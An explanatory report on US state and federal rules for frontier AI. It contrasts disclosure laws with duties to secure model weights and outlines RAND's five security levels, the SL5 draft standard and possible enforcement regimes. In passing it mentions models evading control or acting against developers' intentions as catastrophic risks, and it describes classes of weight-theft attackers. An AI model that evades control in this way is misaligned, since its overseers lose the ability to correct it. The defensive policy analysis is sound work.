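# Disclosure Rules and Security Rules for Frontier AI in the United States, and the Contest Between States and the Federal Government

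## What is the difference between disclosing what a model can do and securing it?

In the United States, the law on the most advanced AI models comes mostly from the states. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a statute on the danger that such a model contributes to a catastrophe, while Congress has enacted none. The three statutes mainly require developers to publish information, such as which dangers they test for and what precautions they take. They do much less to specify how well a developer must protect the model itself against theft or tampering. Some people consider this a sensible first step and others consider it a gap in the law. Their disagreement overlaps with a larger one over whether states should regulate AI development at all.

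### Frontier models and their weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. That total includes any later fine-tuning, according to the text in *California SB 53* (2025) from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. The Act's heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains frontier models and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

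Outsiders can only estimate which models exceed the threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used figures from the research group Epoch AI to count the models above it as of May 2026. It found three, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and none from Anthropic or Google. The count is probably low more because developers publish little about their training runs than because the laws cover few models.

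Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's outputs improve. Each weight scales a signal passing through the network, and together the weights determine how the model turns an input into an output. Once training ends, the weights are data that someone can copy like any other data, though the files are large. In a study of how to protect weights, the research organization RAND (2024) assumed that a frontier model's weights take up several terabytes.

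A model's weights are the product of nearly everything expensive about making it, including the computing time, the training data and the engineers' improvements to the method. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief who has the weights therefore avoids the cost of training. The thief still needs some computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture (the layout of the network), but RAND judged that an attacker might work out the architecture from the weights.

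Most of the developer's safeguards also do not apply to a stolen copy. When a customer uses a model through a website or a programming interface, the request goes to the developer's servers, where filters can block it and staff can notice a pattern of misuse and close the account. A thief who runs the model on another computer avoids these controls. Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and this training is copied with the weights, but whoever holds them can remove it by training the model further. The developer cannot recall or patch the copy. RAND therefore concluded that someone with the weights could abuse a model "without restrictions or monitoring". It counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, that had already occurred of a model among the most capable of its time.

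Some companies publish their models' weights. RAND left these models out of its study because guarding weights is pointless when anyone can download them. For such a model, the most important decision comes before release, when the developer judges whether its abilities are dangerous enough to justify keeping the weights private.

### What a rule is about, and what it demands

Rules for frontier models can be classified by their subject and by what they require of the developer. The subject may be what a model can do, such as help someone make a pathogen, or how well the developer protects the model. The rule may require the developer to disclose something or to take some action. Either subject can be paired with either requirement, which gives four kinds of rule. Public debate tends to merge the two distinctions, as if transparency were always about capabilities and security always about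 action.

| | The developer must say something | The developer must do something |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's capabilities** | Publish the results of tests for biological-weapons risk | Limit the release of a model above a danger threshold |
| **The model's protection** | Describe how it guards the weights | Guard the weights to a set standard |

California's transparency report requirement is a rule about disclosing capabilities. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and in which the model gives expert-level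 help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. If a large frontier developer found that its model gave real help with a nerve agent, it would have to summarize that assessment as it would any other, but the reporting duty would not by itself stop the release.

To stop the release, a legislature needs a rule that requires action. As of September 2025, New York's bill included such a rule, which would bar releases posing "unreasonable" risks of deadly or costly incidents (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*). An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and CSIS found no shutdown requirement in any of the newer bills it examined from California, Illinois, Michigan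 and New York.

California again relies mainly on requiring developers to describe how they protect their models. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. One of the ten topics the Act lists for the framework is how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by outsiders or its own staff, but the Act sets no standard for how good that security has to be.

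European law comes closer to requiring actual protection. The EU's AI Act imposes a cybersecurity duty on makers of the most capable general-purpose models, though CSIS describes the duty as broadly worded and notes that the Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice. A stricter rule would set a required level of protection, perhaps one of RAND's five security levels, which range from stopping amateurs to plausibly stopping the most capable states.

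### Where the state laws fall

The laws of California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to disclose what their models can do and how those models are protected. Developers must describe their security, but the laws set no minimum standard for it, so the common claim that these laws ignore security is half right.

The California Act requires a large frontier developer to comply with its framework as well as publish it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if it does not. So a developer that promises a particular protection for its weights has to deliver that protection. But each developer decides what to promise, so two companies with equally dangerous models may owe quite different levels of care.

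Blurring this distinction makes the laws look stricter than they are. CSIS reports that eight of the nine frameworks it compared, including the California Act and the EU's code, contain security measures. The exception is a proposal by Anthropic. This tally is a fair account of which documents address security but a poor guide to which ones require a developer to meet a given standard, because it counts a duty to describe protection the same as a duty to provide it.

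In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether a developer does what the law or its own framework requires. Such an audit could apply to any of the four kinds of rule. California requires a large frontier developer to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but doesn't require it to use any. New York's final text does the same, according to CSIS, whereas Illinois requires outside evaluation. An audit gives readers more reason to believe what a developer has published, but it doesn't raise the standard, so a developer can pass by following a weak framework.

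Disclosure also works less well for security measures than for capabilities, because a full account of a company's defenses would help attackers. Test results help outsiders judge a model, and developers can often publish them in summary without much harm. The California Act allows a developer to redact what it must to protect its cybersecurity, its trade secrets, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The public description of how a company guards its weights is therefore likely to be the least detailed part of its framework.

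### Who may make the rules

American states can legislate without federal permission because they hold a general power, called the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents. The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution lists. Frontier AI fits awkwardly into this division because a catastrophe would be a matter of public safety, but a model trained in one state serves customers in all of them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, concludes in *AI Federalism* (2025) that frontier development is largely a matter of interstate commerce and that the federal government would ideally be its main regulator. Fu and Phillips-Robins also find the case for federal rules strongest in model development. Under either view, states keep their power to act while Congress has not acted.

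Congress can take that power away through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above conflicting state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains that Congress may preempt state law expressly, or courts may infer preemption when federal regulation leaves no room for state rules or when a state law conflicts with a federal one. In the Supreme Court's example of a conflict, federal law forbids selling avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state forbids selling those with less than 8 percent, so no seller can obey both.

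A federal law that displaces weaker state rules but leaves stronger ones standing is a floor. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law group, gives the Clean Water Act as an example: states may set pollution standards above the federal one, but not below it. A ceiling stops states from going further than the federal rule. The Congressional Research Service describes a car safety case in which federal rules had deliberately let carmakers choose among airbags and other restraints. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that an injured driver could not use state law to argue that the manufacturer should have installed an airbag, because such a claim would have undone that choice. In 2011 the Court allowed a similar claim about a rear seatbelt because it decided that giving carmakers a choice of belts was not an important federal aim. Whether a federal rule is also a ceiling can therefore depend on its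 purpose as well as its wording, unless Congress settles the matter with a savings clause, which expressly preserves some state laws.

The effect of federal preemption on state security rules depends on its breadth. If Congress required transparency reports and preempted only state transparency laws, states could still set a standard for guarding model weights. If Congress instead preempted every state law on frontier models, it would eliminate state security rules without replacing them. Bullock argues that the scope of preemption should match the scope of the accompanying federal policy. SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

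A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. President Donald Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. In discussing it, *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) points out that an executive order announces policy and directs federal officials but is not a statute. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) adds that Congress has not delegated the power to preempt state AI rules in this way. A federal agency's regulation can displace state law, but only if Congress has given the agency authority to issue it.

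Courts can strike down a state law under the dormant Commerce Clause even when Congress has not acted. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts have inferred from that power an unwritten limit on the states. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state business or impose a burden on interstate trade that is clearly excessive compared with the local benefit.

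The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that some state AI proposals fail that comparison because they would burden a national industry and are unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock thinks courts will probably reject this argument, since the frontier laws treat in-state and out-of-state developers alike and judges are reluctant to overrule a legislature's view of what safety is worth. The leading recent case supports him, with qualifications. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, wherever they were raised. All nine justices rejected a near-automatic rule against state laws that control conduct in other states. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023), six accepted that courts may weigh burdens against benefits,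 and five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden.

A state security rule is somewhat more vulnerable to legal challenge than a disclosure rule. Publishing a document costs a large developer little, but guarding weights to a high standard could require it to rebuild networks and data centers in other states. A challenger could then ask the court to weigh a much larger burden.

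## What would a rule on securing AI models require?

The cost of a security rule depends mostly on which attackers a developer must stop. Ordinary good security practice will keep out an amateur, but keeping out the best-funded intelligence services may require new buildings and new kinds of chips. A legislature setting a level of protection therefore needs a scale that matches attackers to the defenses required against them, and a way to check that developers have built those defenses. The scale usually comes from RAND's 2024 study of model weights, but methods of checking are much less developed.

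### Five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways someone might obtain a model's weights, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems. Several of the list's nine categories concern software and passwords, but others concern suppliers, buildings and employees, so a rule limited to computer networks would miss much of the risk.

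RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation. The experts estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each class against an average technology company. RAND then assigned each defense to the lowest security level at which the matching attackers could use the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods could realistically be used by an intelligence agency but not by criminals, so the defenses against them first appear at SL4 or SL5. The scores are rough averages of differing opinions, and RAND adjusted the levels afterwards in discussion with the experts.

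The table's figures for attackers are RAND's original definitions, as reprinted in a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources of one operation | Main protections added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs |
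| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, monitoring of copies, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) | Tightly controlled access, interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of defense |
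| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A fully disconnected network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

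Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 addresses that risk partly by reducing the number of people who can access the weights, and partly by making those people work through software that lets them use a model without copying it. The experts disagreed about how far to reduce the number. Some thought weights could be secure only if at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

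At SL4, the size of the weights helps protect them. A model's answers are tiny by comparison, so a developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, copying out a single terabyte would take more than eleven days, which gives the security team time to notice. RAND would build the limit into hardware, because at this level it no longer trusts software alone at critical points. Some of its experts thought such limits could work with little harm to legitimate use, while others thought they would be both ineffective and disruptive. Confidential computing, in which a processor keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected area of the chip, had much more support. In mid-2024, RAND judged it feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production use.

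The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3's protections would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024. A legislature could therefore cite expert opinion to defend a rule at SL2 or SL3, but a rule at SL4 or SL5 would rest on contested judgments.

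RAND offered its lists as benchmarks for security teams and said explicitly that they were not a complete standard or a compliance regime. It also warned that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, since an attacker can steal a second, poorly guarded copy of the weights however well the first is protected. A rule that let developers pass on an average score could therefore approve a developer with such a gap.

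### Know-how is harder to guard than weights

A thief may also want the methods that produced a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the five-level scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make models cheaper or better. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms roughly every eight months halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds later, if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it.

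A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and researchers' memories, and a researcher can explain some of the most valuable ones in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, half of them at a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco, and identified 44 ways an outsider might acquire such insights. The experts worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference or party.

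The main defense is compartmentalization, dividing the research so that each person knows only what their work requires. At the second level this is an informal habit. At the third, the developer formally defines compartments and enforces them through its access systems. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, and at the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The fifth level also bans remote work on protected insights, restricts travel and includes living quarters on site.

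A legislature could reasonably treat weights and insights differently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second. A rule that required the same high level for both would reach far into researchers' working and private lives, while a rule that covered only weights would let developers decide how to protect their insights.

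### Why the highest level takes years

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is drafting a specification for the highest level, SL5. In March 2026 Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The task force's technical group consists of about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data center operators. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

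The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The catalog leaves blanks for each organization to fill in, and the overlay fills some of them. For example, one control requires an entry vestibule with two sets of interlocking doors at locations the organization chooses, and Thiergart and colleagues specify every entrance and exit of the areas where people can reach protected information. Another control requires two people to approve certain actions, and the draft applies it above all to operations on the most sensitive models and their encryption keys. The additions fall into ten of the catalog's families of controls, from physical protection to supply chains. A legislature that wanted to build on an existing federal standard could see exactly what SL5 adds to it.

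This first version covers only protections that take a long time to put in place. The most sensitive models would run on a network with no outside connection, in rooms shielded against radio signals and normally windowless. A further isolated zone would hold the weights, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave it. The chips would need security features that current ones lack or only partly provide. Thiergart and colleagues warn that manufacturers need years to develop such features and that AI developers must approach them while the chip is still in planning.

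These delays make it hard for a legislature to time a rule. If it waits until a model proves dangerous and then sets a one-year deadline, it may order protection that no developer can provide in time. If it acts early, developers pay for the buildings before anyone knows whether they are necessary. As a compromise, the legislature could require site plans and chip development first and decide later when full protection must begin. Similarly, the task force wants to keep SL5 available without deciding when a company should adopt it.

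The draft would need substantial changes before it could serve as a security rule. Under it, each developer decides which of its models are capable enough to need SL5, and its own chief security officer or site manager accredits the facilities. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material in training data.

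### How well developers protect their models now

There is little public evidence of how secure developers are now, and the two sources cited here are commentators' estimates rather than inspections. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from 2026, puts frontier AI companies at roughly SL3, which should stop criminal groups and insiders but not states. An undated forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, puts most of them at SL2 to SL3 and estimates that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development.

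A reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026 gives some reason to doubt the higher estimate. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorized users reached the company's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. SL3 requires suppliers' security to match the developer's, so a breach through a contractor is evidence against meeting that level. But using a model without permission is different from copying its weights, and the incident does not establish how well Anthropic protected the weights.

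Developers' published frameworks are hard to compare. In a third RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on a mix of security standards, including the 2024 RAND report. The frameworks also differ in the thresholds at which a company promises more protection and in what that protection includes.

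This uncertainty makes it hard to say how much developers would have to change to comply with a rule. If most are already near SL3, a rule at that level would mainly make existing practice compulsory and open it to inspection. If they are nearer SL2, many would have to tighten access to the weights and build insider-threat programs. The case for choosing SL3 does not depend on developers' current security level. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, another online commentary, argues that SL3 suited the models of its time because criminals who stole the weights might publish them.

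### What security rules in other industries suggest

Mitch and colleagues looked for lessons in US security regimes for chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear power, defense contractors, cloud services, health records and payment cards. They also held 17 interviews between January and March 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, though few were current employees of AI companies. In most of these industries, regulators or industry groups had intervened because they thought companies would otherwise spend too little on security. For example, a chemical company bears only part of the harm if someone steals its chemicals or sabotages its plant, and people who live nearby bear much of the rest.

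Mitch and colleagues concluded that a working regime has four elements: a body with the legal authority, staff and expertise to run it; clear security requirements; a way to verify that companies meet them; and consequences for companies that do not. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied. The electric industry, for instance, relied for years on voluntary standards that some companies did not fully follow, until Congress made enforcement possible in 2005. The researchers could not determine which regimes produced the best security, because there is little public data on how well companies perform under them.

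They then designed four approaches for frontier AI and rated each one. In the last column, a high rating means a light burden on companies.

| Approach | Whom it covers | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Keeps burden low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | Low |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that supply federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
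| Industry-led certification | Developers that choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that choose to cooperate | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments about regimes that do not yet exist. They depend largely on whether participation is compulsory. A program that developers can leave cannot demand much of them, which limits the second and third approaches. In favor of industry-led certification, Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that companies may know which measures give the most protection for the money and may be more willing to follow rules they helped to write. Compulsory rules can also encourage box-ticking, and small companies may struggle to comply. Many small defense contractors described existing security requirements as a serious barrier to government work.

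The choice among the four depends largely on how dangerous one expects frontier models to become. Mitch and colleagues do not recommend a single approach. Only government-enforced standards would give every developer of a high-risk model a binding duty.

### One requirement, from bill to penalty

Suppose a legislature requires that "weights must be protected to SL3". Mitch and colleagues describe SAFE-AI, their version of government-enforced standards, in enough detail to show what such a requirement would involve. They assume that Congress passes a law and that the regulator is built from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests advanced models. The strictest duties would apply above the same training threshold as in the state laws.

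The drafters would first have to settle what SL3 means. They could adopt RAND's definition, a system that can likely thwart criminal syndicates and insiders. This would leave developers free to choose their methods, but an inspector would have to judge subjectively whether those methods were good enough. A list of required measures is easier to check, because the inspector can count the people with access to the weights and confirm that sensitive actions need two approvals. But lists become outdated. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and some companies no longer found it relevant. SAFE-AI combines the two approaches, with a fixed list of controls at about SL3 and, for developers of the most powerful models, an additional duty to achieve certain results against state attackers.

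Existing standards already cover parts of the list. RAND's benchmark for SL3, for example, incorporates NIST SP 800-171, a set of federal security requirements for contractors. But when Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures that RAND lists for SL2 to SL4 with five existing standards and guides, they found no detailed standard for several of the most important measures, including monitoring interactions with the weights. A legislature could tell an agency to fill these gaps, but developers would then have no definite duty until the agency finished, and standards bodies tend to work slowly. It could instead refer to RAND's list directly, which would turn informal benchmarks into law.

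Under SAFE-AI, the developer registers its model, assesses its own weaknesses and submits a security plan. Inspectors review the plan, visit the sites, interview staff and compare what they see with what the company wrote. Government specialists test the defenses with simulated attacks. The developer must also report serious security incidents within 72 hours. A state could copy most of this procedure, but SAFE-AI's testers come from federal bodies such as the National Security Agency, which a state cannot direct.

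Other regulators have struggled at this stage because they had too few staff. The number of federal health privacy investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, and at one point only 60 investigators enforced rules that cover more than a million organizations. Slow approval of cloud services led some federal agencies to use uncertified ones. Frontier AI involves far fewer companies, so a small team might be enough. Lack of expertise could be the bigger problem. Mitch and colleagues warn that the government may not have the technical knowledge to write and update the requirements.

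A legislature might save on inspectors by letting developers certify themselves. The Defense Department tried this with its contractors, and a 2019 audit found contractors without basic protections such as multifactor login. Many contractors now need a third-party audit, but these audits depend on good methods. Researchers who tested the scanning tools used to check payment card security found that some did not consistently detect known weaknesses, and that companies had received certificates despite serious flaws.

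Now suppose the inspectors find an extra copy of the weights on a research server outside the main protections. Under SAFE-AI, the regulator issues a corrective action plan, with perhaps 30 days to fix a critical failure or 90 days for a moderate one, and holds monthly meetings to check progress. Most of the regimes in the study work similarly and reserve punishment for serious, repeated or willful violations. This approach suits missing paperwork better than an exposed copy of the weights, which could be stolen before the repair is finished. A security rule for weights would probably need to let the regulator order immediate protection while longer repairs continue.

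If the developer misses its deadlines, the regulator can fine it. The example fines in SAFE-AI start at $100,000 for violations like late incident reports. For systemic failures they start at $10 million, with perhaps another $5 million for each day the problem continues. Mitch and colleagues also suggest capping total fines, for example at 2 percent of annual revenue. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the cap would be $10 million, so the daily fines would add nothing to the initial one. For a developer with $20 billion, the cap would be $400 million, which the initial and daily fines together would reach after 78 days. The regulator could also halt the training or release of frontier models, which may worry a company more than a fine if its rivals are still working.

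An agency has these powers only while the law granting them is in force. The chemical plant program's statutory authority expired in 2023, so the responsible agency can no longer enforce the program's rules.

Inspection findings raise the same secrecy problem as developers' own accounts of their defenses. SAFE-AI would publish general trends without company names, and the regulator could name developers that fail to comply. Other regulators already use publicity as pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts violations and fines on its website, and the federal health department lists breaches that affect more than 500 people. But an outsider who sees only a name and a fine cannot tell whether the regulator was strict enough.

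In other industries, government auditors have helped answer that question. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, discovered the outdated guidance for chemical plants. The health department's inspector general found that the department's audits were too narrow to assess how well organizations protected electronic health records. A legislature could give auditors the same access to AI inspection records, in confidence. It could also require the regulator to publish the dates of each failure and repair once the developer has fixed the weakness.

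## Why have US proposals favoured disclosure over security duties?

The United States has no inspectors who check how well companies guard their frontier models. In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to protect their models against theft and hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The state laws that followed rely mainly on disclosure. Supporters of disclosure have given several reasons for preferring it, some much better than others. Even the best of these may not explain why a law passed, since legislators may choose disclosure simply because companies will accept it.

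### The Biden order of 2023

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on capabilities and security from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a powerful general model with possible military or other dangerous uses. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), a company had to report how it protected the training process against sophisticated threats, who held the model's weights, and what physical and digital measures guarded them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

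This was a disclosure rule because a company with poor security could comply by describing its security accurately. But the reports went to the government rather than the public, so a company could explain its defenses in detail without revealing them to thieves.

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defense, so neither imposing nor ending the duty required a new vote in Congress. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CSIS found that most state bills on frontier models still use the order's computing threshold as their reference point.

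### What SB 1047 would have required

California's SB 1047 went further than the Biden order by requiring developers to protect their models as well as report on that protection. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing, along with some expensive fine-tuned versions. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer had to put in place "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification. These had to suit the model's risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". The bill defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with the skill and resources to attack by several routes, including physical intrusion and deception, and to establish itself inside an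 organization's systems.

State intelligence agencies fit that definition, and they are the attackers that SL4 and SL5 address on RAND's scale. The bill required reasonable protection against such attackers, which is less than protection that would stop them, so it did not demand SL4. It listed no controls, and an auditor or a court would have had to decide what was reasonable. A developer still could not have met the duty by publishing a candid account of weak defenses.

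Developers had to have these protections in place before they began training the model. A duty that begins at release would come too late for this purpose, because the developer may already have held the finished weights for months.

The bill's best-known provision was its "kill switch". A developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant being able to stop training the model and stop running every copy the developer controlled. The switch would not have reached a copy on someone else's computer, whether the developer had published the weights or a thief had taken them. The bill therefore depended on the cybersecurity duty to protect against theft.

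SB 1047 also included ways to check compliance. From 2026, an auditor with access to unredacted documents would have examined each developer every year. The developer would have published a redacted version of the auditor's report, and the attorney general could have requested the full version. A senior executive would have signed an annual statement of compliance, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents, including theft of a model's weights. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

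Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). It was also unusually broad, placing duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters as well as on developers. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time.

In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Newsom (2024) complained mainly about which models the bill covered and did not object to the security duty. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one was using it in a high-risk setting.

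The bill partly addressed the complaint about size, since it would have let a state agency change the computing threshold from 2027. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million minimum, so models that cost less would have stayed exempt, however dangerous they were. Newsom's criticism was fair on this point, but a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10^26 operations and also leaves smaller models out. He may have found a crude threshold more acceptable when the duties attached to it were light.

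### The turn to transparency in 2025

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he commissioned a study to guide future bills. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would run their own safety programs and outsiders could check the companies' claims about those programs. According to CSIS, the report presented transparency as a way to advance research on frontier safety. It also proposed evaluations by independent experts and legal protection for employees who report dangers.

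California legislators were more willing to trust what AI developers disclosed than to require that it be verified. In July 2025 they added a requirement for outside evaluators to SB 53, but they removed it before the final vote.

That same month Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered legislators its own short template, the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. It would require large developers to publish and follow a "Secure Development Framework" and to summarize their test results when they release a model. It would also forbid false statements about compliance and let an attorney general seek penalties after giving the company 30 days to fix a violation.

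Despite the word "secure", the template's list of minimum contents does not include protecting the model's weights. The list covers how a company assesses and limits harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from models that act against their developers' intentions. The template mentions protecting the model only as a reason for redacting the published documents. CSIS called the omission surprising. Anthropic knew about the problem, because its own internal policy drew on RAND's security study. It was probably trying to define a minimum that other companies and a divided Congress could accept, although its proposal did not explain the gap.

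The three state laws are broadly of this kind. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Fast-moving technology and ignorant regulators

The most common argument for disclosure is that AI changes faster than law. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) warned that rigid government standards would be especially counterproductive because methods for evaluating models go out of date within months. This is a strong argument against writing specific capability tests into law. A test that separates dangerous models from safe ones this year may be so easy next year that every model passes, but companies would still have to run it.

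The argument is weaker against security duties, because many security measures do not depend on the model. The next generation of models will need multifactor login, a short list of people with access to the weights, and monitoring of copies, just as this one does. Legislators can also require a result without specifying the method, as SB 1047 did with its reasonableness test. The technology is unsettled mainly at the top of RAND's scale, where experts disagree and some of the necessary chips do not exist. Even there, fast progress is a reason to start early. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, points out that secure data centers take years to build, while models improve in months.

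A related argument is that regulators know too little to write good rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, laid it out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, looking back at the company's earlier position. He cited the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information they need to weigh costs and benefits, and the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people struggle to foresee a technology's effects while those effects are still easy to control. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, Anthropic expected serious dangers but could not say what form they would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Disclosure would first produce evidence that legislators could later use to write narrower rules.

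Outsiders can compare how companies handle dangerous capabilities only if the companies publish information about it, and two nonprofits have already made such comparisons. CSIS cites a rating by SaferAI, which graded the risk management of companies with published safety frameworks and gave the best of them 34 percent. It also cites an index from the Future of Life Institute, which found that three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

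Public disclosure is a poor way to learn about security, however, because companies may withhold the details that an expert would need. A regulator would learn more from confidential reports like those in the Biden order, and still more from an inspection. Gathering evidence also does not guarantee that anyone will act on it; SaferAI's low grades, for example, did not oblige any company to improve.

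### Existing practice and companies' own motives

Disclosure laws are also easier to pass because they require things that leading companies already do. Anthropic noted in 2025 that its template resembled policies that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already adopted. Putting such policies into law still helps because companies cannot then drop them, and voluntary promises are most likely to weaken when keeping them starts to threaten a company's lead. In a December 2025 post on how it would comply with SB 53, Anthropic argued that the law would keep companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition intensified.

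This approach relies on current practice, which may not be good enough. If SaferAI is right that every company it rated had weak or very weak risk management, a law that preserves current practice would mostly keep those weaknesses in place. It may still help with a company that has published nothing.

Some opponents of security rules think companies will protect their weights without being told to. In Arnold's account of this view, companies already want to avoid both a technical catastrophe and Chinese dominance, so the government can leave them alone and use export controls to slow China down. Companies do have a reason to protect their weights, which are very expensive to produce, and it should be enough to make them pay for defenses against ordinary criminals.

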